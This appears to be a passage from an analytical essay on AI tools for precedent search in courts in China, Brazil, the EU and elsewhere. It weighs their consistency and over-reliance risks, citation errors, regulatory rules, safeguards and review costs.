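1. Someone has proposed sending the case to the court's professional judges' meeting or its adjudication committee, two internal bodies that discuss difficult cases.
2. The rule that applies is unclear, or courts have not settled on one.
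3. The court's president or a division head orders a search.
4. Other relevant circumstances call for one.

A similar case is an earlier one that resembles the pending case in its basic facts, disputed points or questions of law. This definition is very broad because one resemblance is enough. For example, two road accident cases can count as similar even if the parties disagree about different things.

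The judge searches four levels of sources in order. China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020) reports how two Supreme People's Court judges, Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, graded their force:

| Level | Source | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding cases | Obvious |
| 2 | The Supreme People's Court's typical (model) cases and other judgments | Strong but implicit |
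| 3 | Reference cases and judgments of the province's high court | Strong but implicit |
| 4 | Judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court | Weak and implicit |

A judge who finds a similar case at one level can stop there. Below the first level, cases from the past three years take priority. The implicit force comes from higher courts' power to review lower courts' rulings.

The judge must present the search results when the panel deliberates and include them in the trial report or a separate search report. If a party cites a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. If a party cites any other ruling, the court can respond less formally. A separate procedure exists for resolving conflicts between rulings found in the search.

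*SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System* (China Justice Observer, 2022) notes that measures issued in November 2021 widened the duty to search for similar cases in the Supreme People's Court's own cases. Yuan's *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts* quotes nine situations that trigger a search, including mass disputes, sensitive cases and any case in which a party relies on a guiding case. A panel that wants to depart from a guiding case or from the court's earlier judgments should propose taking its draft to the professional judges' meeting. A panel that agrees with the search results can usually decide on its own.

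### The case database and the daily search

The courts also built a smaller, edited collection, the People's Court Case Database. It opened in February 2024 with 3,711 cases, including 1,643 civil and 1,453 criminal cases, according to Mondaq's *The People's Court Case Database Is Open to the Public*. Zhu puts it at more than 5,300 entries in the court's 2026 report. Most are *reference cases*, which rank just below guiding cases. The Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog about the court, counted 5,216 reference cases in December 2025.

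Zhou, Si and colleagues (2024), who run the database, write in *人民法院案例库若干重要问题解读* (an explanation of key questions about the database) that courts at every level should search it when they hear cases and consider the similar cases they find. That is broader than the four situations in the 2020 rules. *Update on the People’s Court Case Database* (Finder, 2024) reports that a judge's use of the database also counts in performance reviews.

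A small, vetted collection should make search results more uniform, but it often won't contain a close match. The collection has one entry for roughly every 6,800 matters the courts conclude in a year. Finder's 2024 search for "sexual harassment" returned only three cases. Experienced judges in major cities told Finder that the collection had too few cases in each field to compare, and one complained that the summaries left out too many facts. Judges need those facts to distinguish a case.

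Most searches therefore go beyond the database. Yuan, who interned at three Chinese courts between 2018 and 2022, reports that a judge's assistant or an intern usually does the search, using whichever public or commercial database they prefer. They filter by the type of claim, add legal keywords and jump to the fixed phrase that opens the court's reasoning. Shanghai's courts had software that suggested similar cases automatically, but Yuan seldom used it because it often found too few cases or the wrong ones.

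The software may have improved since then, but in March 2026 a deputy to China's legislature was still asking for AI filtering and search by meaning to be added to the case database, according to China Daily's *Feedback from NPC deputies help top court upgrade case database* (2026). In terms of the worked example, Chinese judges are closer to using many different tools than to following one.

### What published judgments reveal

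Judgments give some idea of what courts do with these cases. A keyword search of China Judgments Online, the courts' public database, returned 10,105 judgments that mentioned guiding cases (2019 to 2021) or similar-case search (mid-2020 to the end of 2021). Many of the supposed guiding cases were actually other kinds of ruling, and some judgments belonged to the same dispute. After these were taken out or combined, 806 cases remained on guiding cases and 2,883 on similar-case search:

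| What the court did | Guiding cases | Similar-case search |
|---|---|---|
| Used an earlier case | 197 (24%) | 171 (6%) |
| Responded or searched, but did not use one | 74 (9%) | 254 (9%) |
| Did not respond to a litigant who raised it | 524 (65%) | 2,458 (85%) |
| Other | 11 (1%) | None |

In 173 of the 197 cases that used a guiding case, the court raised it on its own initiative. When litigants cited one, the court followed it only 24 times out of 622 and usually ignored the citation, although the rules require a response. The figures for similar-case search are a poor measure of how often judges search, because litigants had raised the subject in 2,626 of the 2,883 cases and a judge can search without mentioning it.

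The earlier cases also carried limited weight. No appeal court in the collection expressly overturned a ruling because the lower court had failed to follow a guiding case. A few ordered a new trial because the lower court had not searched for similar cases or had not answered a litigant's citation, so they enforced the duty to search more strictly than the duty to follow. One trial judge acknowledged feeling weakly bound by rulings of the court directly above. A nearby court that hears appeals may influence a judge more than a guiding case from Beijing does.

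Judges read guiding cases narrowly. In the most cited one, number 24, a car hit a pedestrian whose osteoporosis had contributed 25% to the injury, and the court did not reduce the compensation. Later courts mostly applied this rule only to traffic accidents covered by compulsory insurance. Some treated brittle bones as a natural effect of age, unlike illnesses such as heart disease, and cut compensation for victims with such illnesses by as much as 80% or 90%. A lawyer would have to read those cases to tell whether the courts properly distinguished them from case 24 or treated similar victims differently.

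This evidence shows that a search rule changed what some judges write, but it doesn't isolate the effect of software. The judgments almost never identify the similar cases a search found, and the search reports go into a part of the file that the parties can't see. The data also end less than 18 months after the rule took effect. Above all, they contain no comparison of outcomes in similar cases with and without a search.

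Comparing rulings from before and after 2020 would not fully solve this, because many judges were already searching for similar cases before then. Zhang's *论类似案件应当类似审判*, which argues that similar cases should be judged similarly, cites a survey of ten pilot courts in Sichuan from 2011 and 2012 in which 93.7% of judges said they habitually looked for similar cases. People tend to exaggerate good habits in surveys, but even half that share would make the comparison less clear.

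*Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (Chen, 2024) comes closer to measuring consistency. It compared the wording of 523 Chinese judgments and found that the more similar two cases were, the more similar the courts' reasoning was. But the similarity of the cases had no significant link to the difference between their sentences. Judges may be borrowing each other's language without giving the same punishment. Or word counts may miss the facts that determine a sentence, in which case the punishments might be more consistent than they look.

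### How a search can expose a conflict or hide one

A search is most obviously useful when a judge doesn't know that a relevant ruling exists. It can also reveal that courts are divided. In 2018, Yuan saw a report in which a judge's assistant at a regional branch of the Supreme People's Court had found a contrary ruling by another branch. The assistant refuted it point by point and cited provincial high courts in support. The judges may still have chosen the worse position, but they knew about both.

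The order of search results affects whether the next judge learns that earlier rulings conflict. Suppose two equally well-reasoned rulings answer the same question differently, and one has six citations while the other has four. If a tool ranks rulings by citations and judges cite whichever comes first, the totals after another 100 cases will be 106 and 4. If judges instead read both and cited one at random, the totals would be about 56 and 54. The tool would make rulings almost perfectly consistent, but an initial difference of two citations would determine which answer courts followed.

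The problem gets worse if developers retrain the tool on the new citations, because it learns from its own earlier rankings. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a court. Of the 173 guiding-case citations that courts made on their own initiative, 101 were to guiding case 24, but that case concerns traffic accidents, which are common, so it could just be relevant more often. A court could test for the effect by randomly swapping the order of equally relevant results and checking whether judges cite the top one more often. China's preference for recent cases offers some protection because frequently cited older cases eventually drop down the list, but sound older rulings drop too.

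A judge can miss contrary rulings even without a feedback loop. Suppose 70 of 100 relevant rulings favour insurers and 30 favour victims. A judge who reads ten at random has only about a 2% chance of seeing none for the victims. If the tool lists the rulings for insurers first, perhaps because they share standard phrases, a judge who reads the first ten will see none for the victims. The rule that lets a judge stop at the first level with a match can have the same effect with any software.

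Some rulings are missing from the collection. Zhu reports that Chinese courts put almost 11 million judgments online in 2025, about 30 for every 100 matters concluded. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because not every matter ends in a judgment that courts would publish. Caixin Global's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) found that courts in several regions routinely removed case numbers and judges' names until the Supreme People's Court objected in January 2026. Without a case number, it is hard to check whether two search results come from the same dispute.

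Gaps in the published rulings do the most damage when they are one-sided. If courts grant and reject a type of claim equally often but publish 90% of the rejections and only 30% of the grants, 75% of the published rulings will be rejections. Every judge who searches them will see this false majority, and judges who follow it may gradually make rejection the more common outcome.

A search can also find cases that look alike but raise different legal questions. Two reports of minor collisions may be almost identical, but in one the parties dispute whether the victim's illness should reduce the compensation, and in the other whether the driver's insurance had expired. A case about a dog attack on a frail victim would match the first better, even though the two share few words. Sun (2024), in *The Dilemmas and Breakthroughs of Applying Similar Cases in Adjudication*, argues that judges may rely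 on an earlier case only after establishing that it is similar in substance. This takes legal judgment, and a busy judge may be tempted to skip that step when the similarity score is high.

Some Chinese judges have used similar cases to settle facts as well as law. One looked up the usual daily compensation for the loss of a lorry in the city, which spared the parties the cost of proving it. Another used earlier litigation to learn about a married couple's finances. The lorry search probably made awards more uniform, but if the first court got the figure wrong, later courts will repeat the error without hearing evidence.

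### The argument about conformity

Critics worry more about what happens to a judge who rejects a match than about bad matches. The Diplomat (2019) described software in some Chinese courts that warned a judge's superiors when a ruling differed significantly from similar cases, mainly in sentencing. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo drew on fieldwork and court documents to argue that such systems now pressure judges to conform. Judges whose drafts trigger an alert must justify the difference to the court's leaders before proceeding. Judges in one Jiangsu court called a drafting system "multiple-choice justice".

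The pressure matters even if judges are allowed to depart from the results. Suppose a search gives the wrong answer in ten cases out of 100 and the judge notices eight of the errors. If departing from the result takes one paragraph in the judgment, the judge will probably correct all eight, leaving two wrong rulings. If it takes a meeting with superiors, the judge might correct only three, which would leave seven wrong rulings but make the rulings as a whole look more consistent.

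Luo gives no figures for how many alerts the systems issue or how many drafts judges change as a result. In the judgments from 2019 to 2021, courts ignored most of the guiding cases that litigants cited, which suggests that conformity was far from complete. But a litigant's citation puts much less pressure on a judge than a superior's question does, and an internal alert would not be visible in a published judgment.

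Commentators also disagree about what the searches are for. In an exchange on the Supreme People's Court Monitor, Yuan accepted the legal scholar Donald Clarke's view that the court uses them much as a bureaucracy would, to reduce errors and maintain cohesion. Yuan agreed that internal consistency was arguably a stronger motive than respect for precedent.

The reply to the critics is that unequal treatment is itself an injustice. If two people commit the same theft and one goes to prison for twice as long because a different judge heard the case, that judge's independence does not make the difference fair. Zhang argues that treating similar cases similarly is a basic requirement of formal justice and restrains arbitrary judges. *The Generality of Law as the Root of "Treating Like Cases Alike"* holds that like treatment has a value separate from correct application of the law. Its evidence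 is that courts follow even mistaken precedents.

This reply is strong when a judge departs from the average ruling for no reason, but weaker when the judge has noticed a real difference in the case. Zhou (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* (a critical look at "same case, same judgment" in criminal law), points out that no two cases are exactly the same, and separates unjustified disparities from differences that keep each punishment proportionate to the crime. Software that measures only how far a draft is from the average ruling cannot distinguish them and will send alerts about both.

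Requiring judges to give reasons for a departure is reasonable, and common-law courts expect it too, but it matters who can read those reasons. A common-law judge distinguishes a precedent in a public judgment, which the losing party can challenge on appeal. A Chinese judge may have to explain the departure to superiors, while the search report stays in a closed file. Opening the reports to the parties would keep most of the protection against arbitrary rulings and let a litigant argue that a supposedly similar case was not similar.

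### Experiments with judges and AI

To show that search improves consistency, an experiment would have to measure how often judges agree with and without it. The recent experiments mostly measure something else, but they provide some useful evidence.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) estimates how consistent rulings are without AI assistance by comparing pairs of similar past cases. When one judge decided both cases, most judges reached the same result 60% to 80% of the time. Different judges agreed only slightly more often than chance. In the worked example, 70% agreement would imply that each judge errs in about 18% of cases. The real figure may well be lower, because the paired cases were not identical and some of the differences between rulings were probably justified.

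*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts in Pakistan to three groups. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. JudgeGPT searches 128,292 rulings and 943 laws, selects the ten most relevant passages and writes an answer with citations, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

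In a district where about 20% of the judges had JudgeGPT and the specific training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that quality did not suffer, which is reasonable for errors that litigants can spot. But the appeal rate is a poor guide to shared errors, for the reason given earlier. It will take years for enough appeals to finish to show how often higher courts reverse these rulings.

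The trial was also only partly a test of precedent search. Judges mainly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The specific training steered them towards improving their text and away from open-ended legal questions, which was sensible because answers to such questions are harder to verify. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges who rely on a tool to find the right precedent.

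Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) measured errors directly in a smaller study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They built an assistant for cases that a claimant may win because the defendant never responded. It checks the file against a list of legal requirements and quotes the documents that support each conclusion. For requirements that involved searching many documents, users made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time.

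Better accuracy of this kind tends to make rulings more consistent. If a 62% reduction lowered each judge's error rate from 10% to 3.8%, and the remaining errors were unrelated, disagreement between two judges would fall from 18% to about 7%. But following a checklist of fixed requirements is easier than deciding whether a precedent applies, so the gain for precedent search could be smaller.

Two other studies tested language models in place of judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had earlier decided. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent correctly and, unlike the judges, was not influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was. This suggests that a model can remove one source of inconsistency, although the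 experiment didn't test whether judges would take its advice.

A model can introduce inconsistency of its own. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that a model often gave different answers to the same hard legal question, even with the same facts and law. Two judges who follow the same model without question could therefore disagree. Newer models may be more consistent, but a court should test this by asking its tool the same question several times.

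Researchers could test consistency directly with existing technology. They could give the same case files to pairs of judges, let half of the pairs use the search tool, and have a panel of experts settle the right answers beforehand. To detect a fall in disagreement from 18% to 9% at conventional levels of significance and power, they would need about 220 pairs in each group if each pair decided one case. That is 880 judges, fewer than took part in the Pakistani trial. The researchers should also include some files for which the tool is known to return the wrong precedent, and count how many pairs make the same mistake.

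## Who answers for a wrong match

A judge who applies the wrong precedent normally answers for it on appeal, where the losing party can challenge the reasons given in the judgment. Article 489 of Brazil's Civil Procedure Code requires a judge who relies on a precedent to identify its grounds and show that the case fits them. A judge who declines to follow a precedent that a party has cited must show that the case differs or that the precedent no longer stands.

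Both duties start once someone has put a precedent before the judge, but a search tool is used before that. Suppose a public servant sues for a raise that a statute already grants. The tool lists precedent 37 first and a ruling that distinguished it thirtieth. The judge reads the first five results, applies precedent 37 and explains why. Nothing in the judgment shows that there was a list, what was on it, or where the judge stopped reading.

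The servant can still challenge the use of precedent 37, because the judgment names it. But the servant can object to the absence of the ruling ranked thirtieth only if their own lawyer finds it, so litigants with the weakest legal help are the least protected.

People other than the judge also affect the result. In the earlier example of a search for 50 true matches, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 found 13 more of them but added 17 false ones. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many litigants to misclassify in order to classify others correctly, and a court may well leave that decision to its technology department, which doesn't have to give reasons to anyone. A judge cannot explain the absence of a ruling that the tool never displayed, which is a problem with the simple approach of holding the judge responsible for everything.

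### What experiments show about over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice in a case one would have decided correctly alone. Average accuracy can hide it. Suppose a judge working alone chooses the right precedent in 85 cases out of 100, and a tool does so in 90. A judge who always follows the tool gets five more cases right overall. But if the judge alone would have been right in eight of the ten cases the tool gets wrong, following the tool corrects 13 errors and introduces eight. To detect over-reliance, researchers need to compare the judge alone, the tool alone and the judge with the tool on the same kind of case.

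In the largest recent trial with judges, which involved 1,559 judges in Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues found that training designed for JudgeGPT made judges use it about four times as much as general training did. Their later opinions contained more text that a detector classified as AI-generated. The researchers found no decline in readability or in a quality score that a language model assigned and experts had validated. These are useful checks on the writing, but a well-written opinion can apply the wrong precedent. None of the reported tests gave judges a precedent known to be wrong and counted how many followed it.

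Even if a trial did this, its result might not hold elsewhere. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) criticises earlier studies for treating a judge's tendency to follow an algorithm as a fixed personal trait, and models it as also depending on how the researchers set up the experiment. A court should therefore measure reliance with its own caseload and staff before using a figure from another country.

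Human review seems to make people more comfortable with algorithms. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People see decisions by a machine as less fair than decisions by a human judge, but the gap narrowed when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Fairness ratings can't show whether the human reviewer catches mistakes, so a court could gain public trust from a review that changes almost nothing.

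The evidence that people rely too much on precedent tools is therefore mostly indirect. Over-reliance is plausible, since a busy analyst has good reason to accept a suggestion that is usually right, but these studies don't show how often judges accept a wrong one.

### Invented citations and wrong matches

Courts have much more experience with a different error, the invented citation, in which a language model gives the name and number of a ruling that no court issued. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve material fabricated by AI. Most concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

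A wrong match is a real precedent that does not apply to the case. A classifier that chooses from a fixed list of súmulas cannot invent one, so it avoids the first problem entirely while remaining open to the second. Different checks expose different errors:

| Error | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A ruling that no court issued | Looking up the citation |
| False quotation | A real ruling, with a sentence it doesn't contain | Searching the ruling's text |
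| Misstated outcome | A granted motion described as denied | Reading how the ruling ends |
| Outdated law | A precedent that a later court overruled | A citator, if its flags are right |
| Wrong match | Precedent 37 applied to a raise that a statute grants | Comparing the precedent with the new case |
| Missed precedent | A distinguishing ruling that nobody found | A fresh search |

The first two checks need little legal judgment, and software can do them in seconds. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks says that a successful lookup shows only that the case exists, and that checking whether it supports the point still "takes a careful read".

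Checking that cited decisions exist does not catch every error, as a withdrawn opinion from New Jersey shows. On 30 June 2025, US District Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion in a securities case, *In re CorMedix*. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers reported errors in it, which Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed in a letter to the judge. According to the lawyers, the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had not made and quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and it described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them. The cited decisions were real, so confirming that they existed would not have revealed these errors.

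Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against chambers policy. The court then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation check. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter and issued a new one in August.

The record contains little about what went wrong. Grassley complained that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote stating that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The sentence he quotes doesn't mention AI, so someone who read only that footnote would not learn that an intern had relied on a chatbot. The public learned this from press reports and Grassley's questions.

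On 23 July 2025, the day Neals withdrew the *CorMedix* opinion, US District Judge Henry Wingate replaced a temporary restraining order in a Mississippi case. Wingate (2025) reported that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the original order, and that this draft, like the one in *CorMedix*, had skipped the normal review. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. The printouts will expose invented cases and make false quotations easy to find. They won't reveal a precedent that nobody cited, and they will expose a wrong match only if the second clerk also reads the case file.

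Both judges blamed human error, which is fair, since ordinary review would probably have caught many of these mistakes. Wrong matches are harder to catch this way. Opposing lawyers found the *CorMedix* errors by checking the citations against their sources, but with a wrong match the citation and quotation are accurate, and the lawyer has to persuade a court that the facts or the legal question differ. The losing side may make the same argument whether a program or the judge chose the precedent, which also makes wrong matches hard to count. The 2,000 decisions involving fabricated material therefore don't show how common wrong matches are.

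### What the rules cover

Brazil, the European Union and China have all written rules on AI in courts, but they differ on which uses count as harmless search and which as risky advice.

Brazil's rules come from the National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which supervises all the country's courts except the STF. The rules therefore cover the STJ's tools but not the STF's Victor. The council's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) treats sorting and grouping cases as low-risk. It also treats detecting relevant precedents for a court's internal use as low-risk, provided that the tool does not replace human assessment. A tool becomes high-risk when it reaches conclusions about how a precedent applies to particular facts.

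That distinction is hard to maintain when a category has automatic consequences. If a tool at another court suggests "Theme 660" for an appeal, it has formally detected a precedent, which is low-risk. But a match to Theme 660 normally ends the appeal, so an analyst who accepts the label also accepts a conclusion. The resolution lets a national committee reclassify a tool as high-risk, and tools whose suggestions can end a case are good candidates.

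Only high-risk tools need an impact assessment with public conclusions and, where technically possible, automatic logs of how they operate. Every tool must come with a public account of its performance and risk of error. Courts must report "adverse events" to the committee within 72 hours. The definition of these events covers harm to the provision of services. It does not mention wrong matches, though a batch of them could qualify.

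The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes as high-risk those systems that courts use for help in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to a concrete set of facts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) work through examples that bear directly on precedent search:

| System | Position in the draft guidelines |
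|---|---|
| Analyses the facts, then picks precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Groups repetitive cases, finds similar rulings and prepares text for the decision | High-risk |
| Only groups cases by recurring facts | Possibly exempt, as preparation |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Sorts new claims and recommends whether to admit them | High-risk, even if staff review the result |
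| Searches case law by keyword or in ordinary language | Not high-risk |

On this reading, a system like Victor would probably be high-risk in Europe, because the theme assigned to an appeal can determine whether the court admits it. The Commission also says that a provider can't avoid the category just by adding a human reviewer. This is sensible, because little is known about which errors such reviewers catch.

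The boundary around search is less convincing. A judge who types "handcuffs, no risk of escape" into a database is searching in ordinary language, while one who pastes in two pages of facts is using the tool to analyse them and select precedents. The same embedding model could do both jobs, with the same risk of hiding a contrary ruling. The guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, so the provider's description of the product could determine its classification.

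None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for this group of systems. The guidelines are only a draft, and ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that they are not legally binding.

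China's guidance covers the widest range of court tools. *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued by the Supreme People's Court, encourages courts to develop software that sends judges similar cases, separates simple cases from complex ones and warns of rulings that deviate from the norm. Under this guidance, AI output is for reference only, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it. Users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

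Under these provisions, a judge may switch off the tool that suggests similar cases, but another tool may still alert the judge's superiors if the judgment looks unusual. The right to refuse would be stronger if it covered both tools. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

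The main requirements compare as follows. The European row describes high-risk systems once the duties apply:

| Rules | Human review | Disclosure | Logs | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Judges must be able to change any AI output | Courts tell outside users that they use AI, but mentioning it in a ruling is optional | Labels for AI output in all systems; operating logs for high-risk ones | Regular audits for high-risk systems, periodic monitoring for the rest |
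| European Union | Overseers must be able to override the system and be aware of over-reliance | Users of the system inform the people whose cases it affects | Automatic, kept for at least six months | Mostly the provider's own assessment, then monitoring |
| China | Output is for reference only | Users learn the tool's limits; no duty to tell the parties | Results must be traceable, with no set log format | Evaluation and registration by authorities, plus ethics reviews |

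Disclosure guidance is weaker in the United States. The federal courts' interim guidance from July 2025 suggests that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

China has been stricter with lawyers than with courts. The University of Oxford reports that a maritime court in Xiamen ruled in 2025 that lawyers must fully disclose their use of AI. A litigant there may therefore have to reveal that a program found the cases cited in a brief, but the judge need not reveal how the court found the cases it cites.

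All these rules leave the decision with a person. None expressly requires a court to give the parties the list of precedents the tool suggested, including those the judge rejected. The parties can identify who is responsible for the ruling, but they can't find out how much of the choice of precedents that person made.

### Safeguards and the failures they would catch

The simplest change is for a tool to list, next to each suggested precedent, cases in which a court refused to apply it. For precedent 37, these would include the complaints about teachers' holidays in Acre, which are very useful to a judge deciding whether the precedent fits.

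This would help with precedents that look right until someone points out the distinction, but not if the relevant precedent were missing from the list. It also requires reliable labels for how later courts treated a precedent, which are hard to produce even for commercial citators. And the judge needs to see the date and rank of each contrary ruling, or an obsolete decision could make settled law look uncertain.

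Recording suggestions and rejections would expose careless review. A useful log would contain the precedents the tool offered, their scores and order, the model version, and which results the user opened, accepted or rejected. Suppose a blind rereading of a random sample finds that 10% of suggestions are wrong, while the log shows that analysts reject only 3%. Even if every rejection was correct, analysts accepted wrong suggestions at least 7% of the time, missing at least 70% of the tool's errors. A court could calculate this figure from its normal work, without running an experiment.

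Storing such a log costs little, but a court president could use it to find judges who often depart from the tool. If judges think that each rejection will count against them, they will reject fewer matches, and the log will make the problem worse. The log should therefore go to independent auditors, and the parties should receive the entries for their own case.

Error rates for each precedent would show weaknesses that an overall average hides, since a system can be right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on a rarely used theme. Lawyers could check Victor's original 27 themes by rereading 100 randomly chosen suggestions for each. At five minutes per suggestion, this would take one person 225 hours, or about six weeks. If the true accuracy were 90%, the margin of error for each theme would be about six percentage points either way, which is small enough to spot a theme with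 only 70% accuracy. Publishing the results would help lawyers decide whether to contest a match they suspect is wrong.

None of those measures would find cases that the tool failed to match, and the parties may have no reason to report them. A court can look for them by reading unmatched cases at random. Reading twenty a week would take less than two hours and cover about 1,000 a year. If the tool had missed a precedent in 1% of them, the readers would have about ten examples to learn from. Of all these safeguards, this is probably the most useful for the time it takes.

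Notifying the parties would bring in people who know facts that the file doesn't make clear. The notice should name the suggested precedent, state that a program proposed it, and explain how to object. If it arrives before the decision, a party can point out in a paragraph that a statute grants the disputed raise, instead of having to appeal afterwards. If 100 of every 1,000 parties objected and each objection took 15 minutes to read, reading them would take 25 hours. Parties without lawyers would benefit least, so notice can't replace the court's own checks.

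A court can also have the judge choose a precedent first and then use the tool to search for anything the judge missed. The judge's first choice is then independent of the tool, and any difference between that choice and the tool's results prompts a second look. The European draft guidelines exempt a comparable system, one that compares a finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft overlooked, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. Using the tool only after the judge has searched improves accuracy but saves little time.

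Ideally, courts should find a tool's weaknesses before it affects anyone's case. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test leading models. Tests of precedent search should include cases that resemble a precedent but fall outside it, because an ordinary sample may contain very few.

### When review costs more than the tool saves

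Every safeguard takes time, and slow courts also harm people, such as those who wait years for a judgment on a land dispute. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with eight in Brazil and 22 in the European Union. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with typical exposure to JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved 1,848 more cases a year. They estimate net savings of about $38.50 for every dollar spent, or at least $10 under more cautious assumptions.

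A tool's mistakes should be compared with the errors people make when searching without one, not with the work of a perfect clerk who has unlimited time. Tinarrage and colleagues' keyword search missed many rulings that their classifiers found. Less experienced lawyers may benefit even more from assistance. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with law students that provides evidence that AI can make legal work more efficient.

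A fair comparison has to count both time and errors. Suppose an analyst working alone needs ten minutes to find the theme of an appeal and gets 5% wrong. A tool is wrong in 100 appeals out of 1,000. A quick check of its suggestion takes two minutes and catches 40 of those errors, while a careful check takes six minutes and catches 90. After catching an error, the analyst starts again from scratch:

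| Method | Hours per 1,000 appeals | Wrong themes left |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 167 | 50 |
| Tool with quick check | 40 | 62 |
| Tool with careful check | 115 | About 15 |

With a careful check, the tool saves 52 hours and removes most of the errors. A quick check saves far more time but leaves more litigants under the wrong theme than before. A manager who looks only at the hours will prefer the quick check.

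The careful check takes 75 hours more than the quick one and prevents about 47 wrong themes, which is roughly 95 minutes per error prevented. If a wrong theme leads to an internal appeal before a panel of judges, correcting it could easily take longer than that. But if only one in five wronged litigants appeals, correcting each successful challenge would have to take nearly eight hours before the careful check saved court time. A court that counts only its own hours will therefore check least where litigants are least able to complain, so it also has to count the harm to those who never appeal.

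In this example, the tool no longer saves time if careful review takes more than about nine minutes per appeal. Review could take that long for broad themes such as Theme 339, where the analyst has to read the whole appeal. For a narrow theme such as the 47.11% pay adjustment, reading one page may be enough. A court could have the tool suggest narrow themes at the start, and have analysts classify the broad ones themselves before they see the tool's answer.
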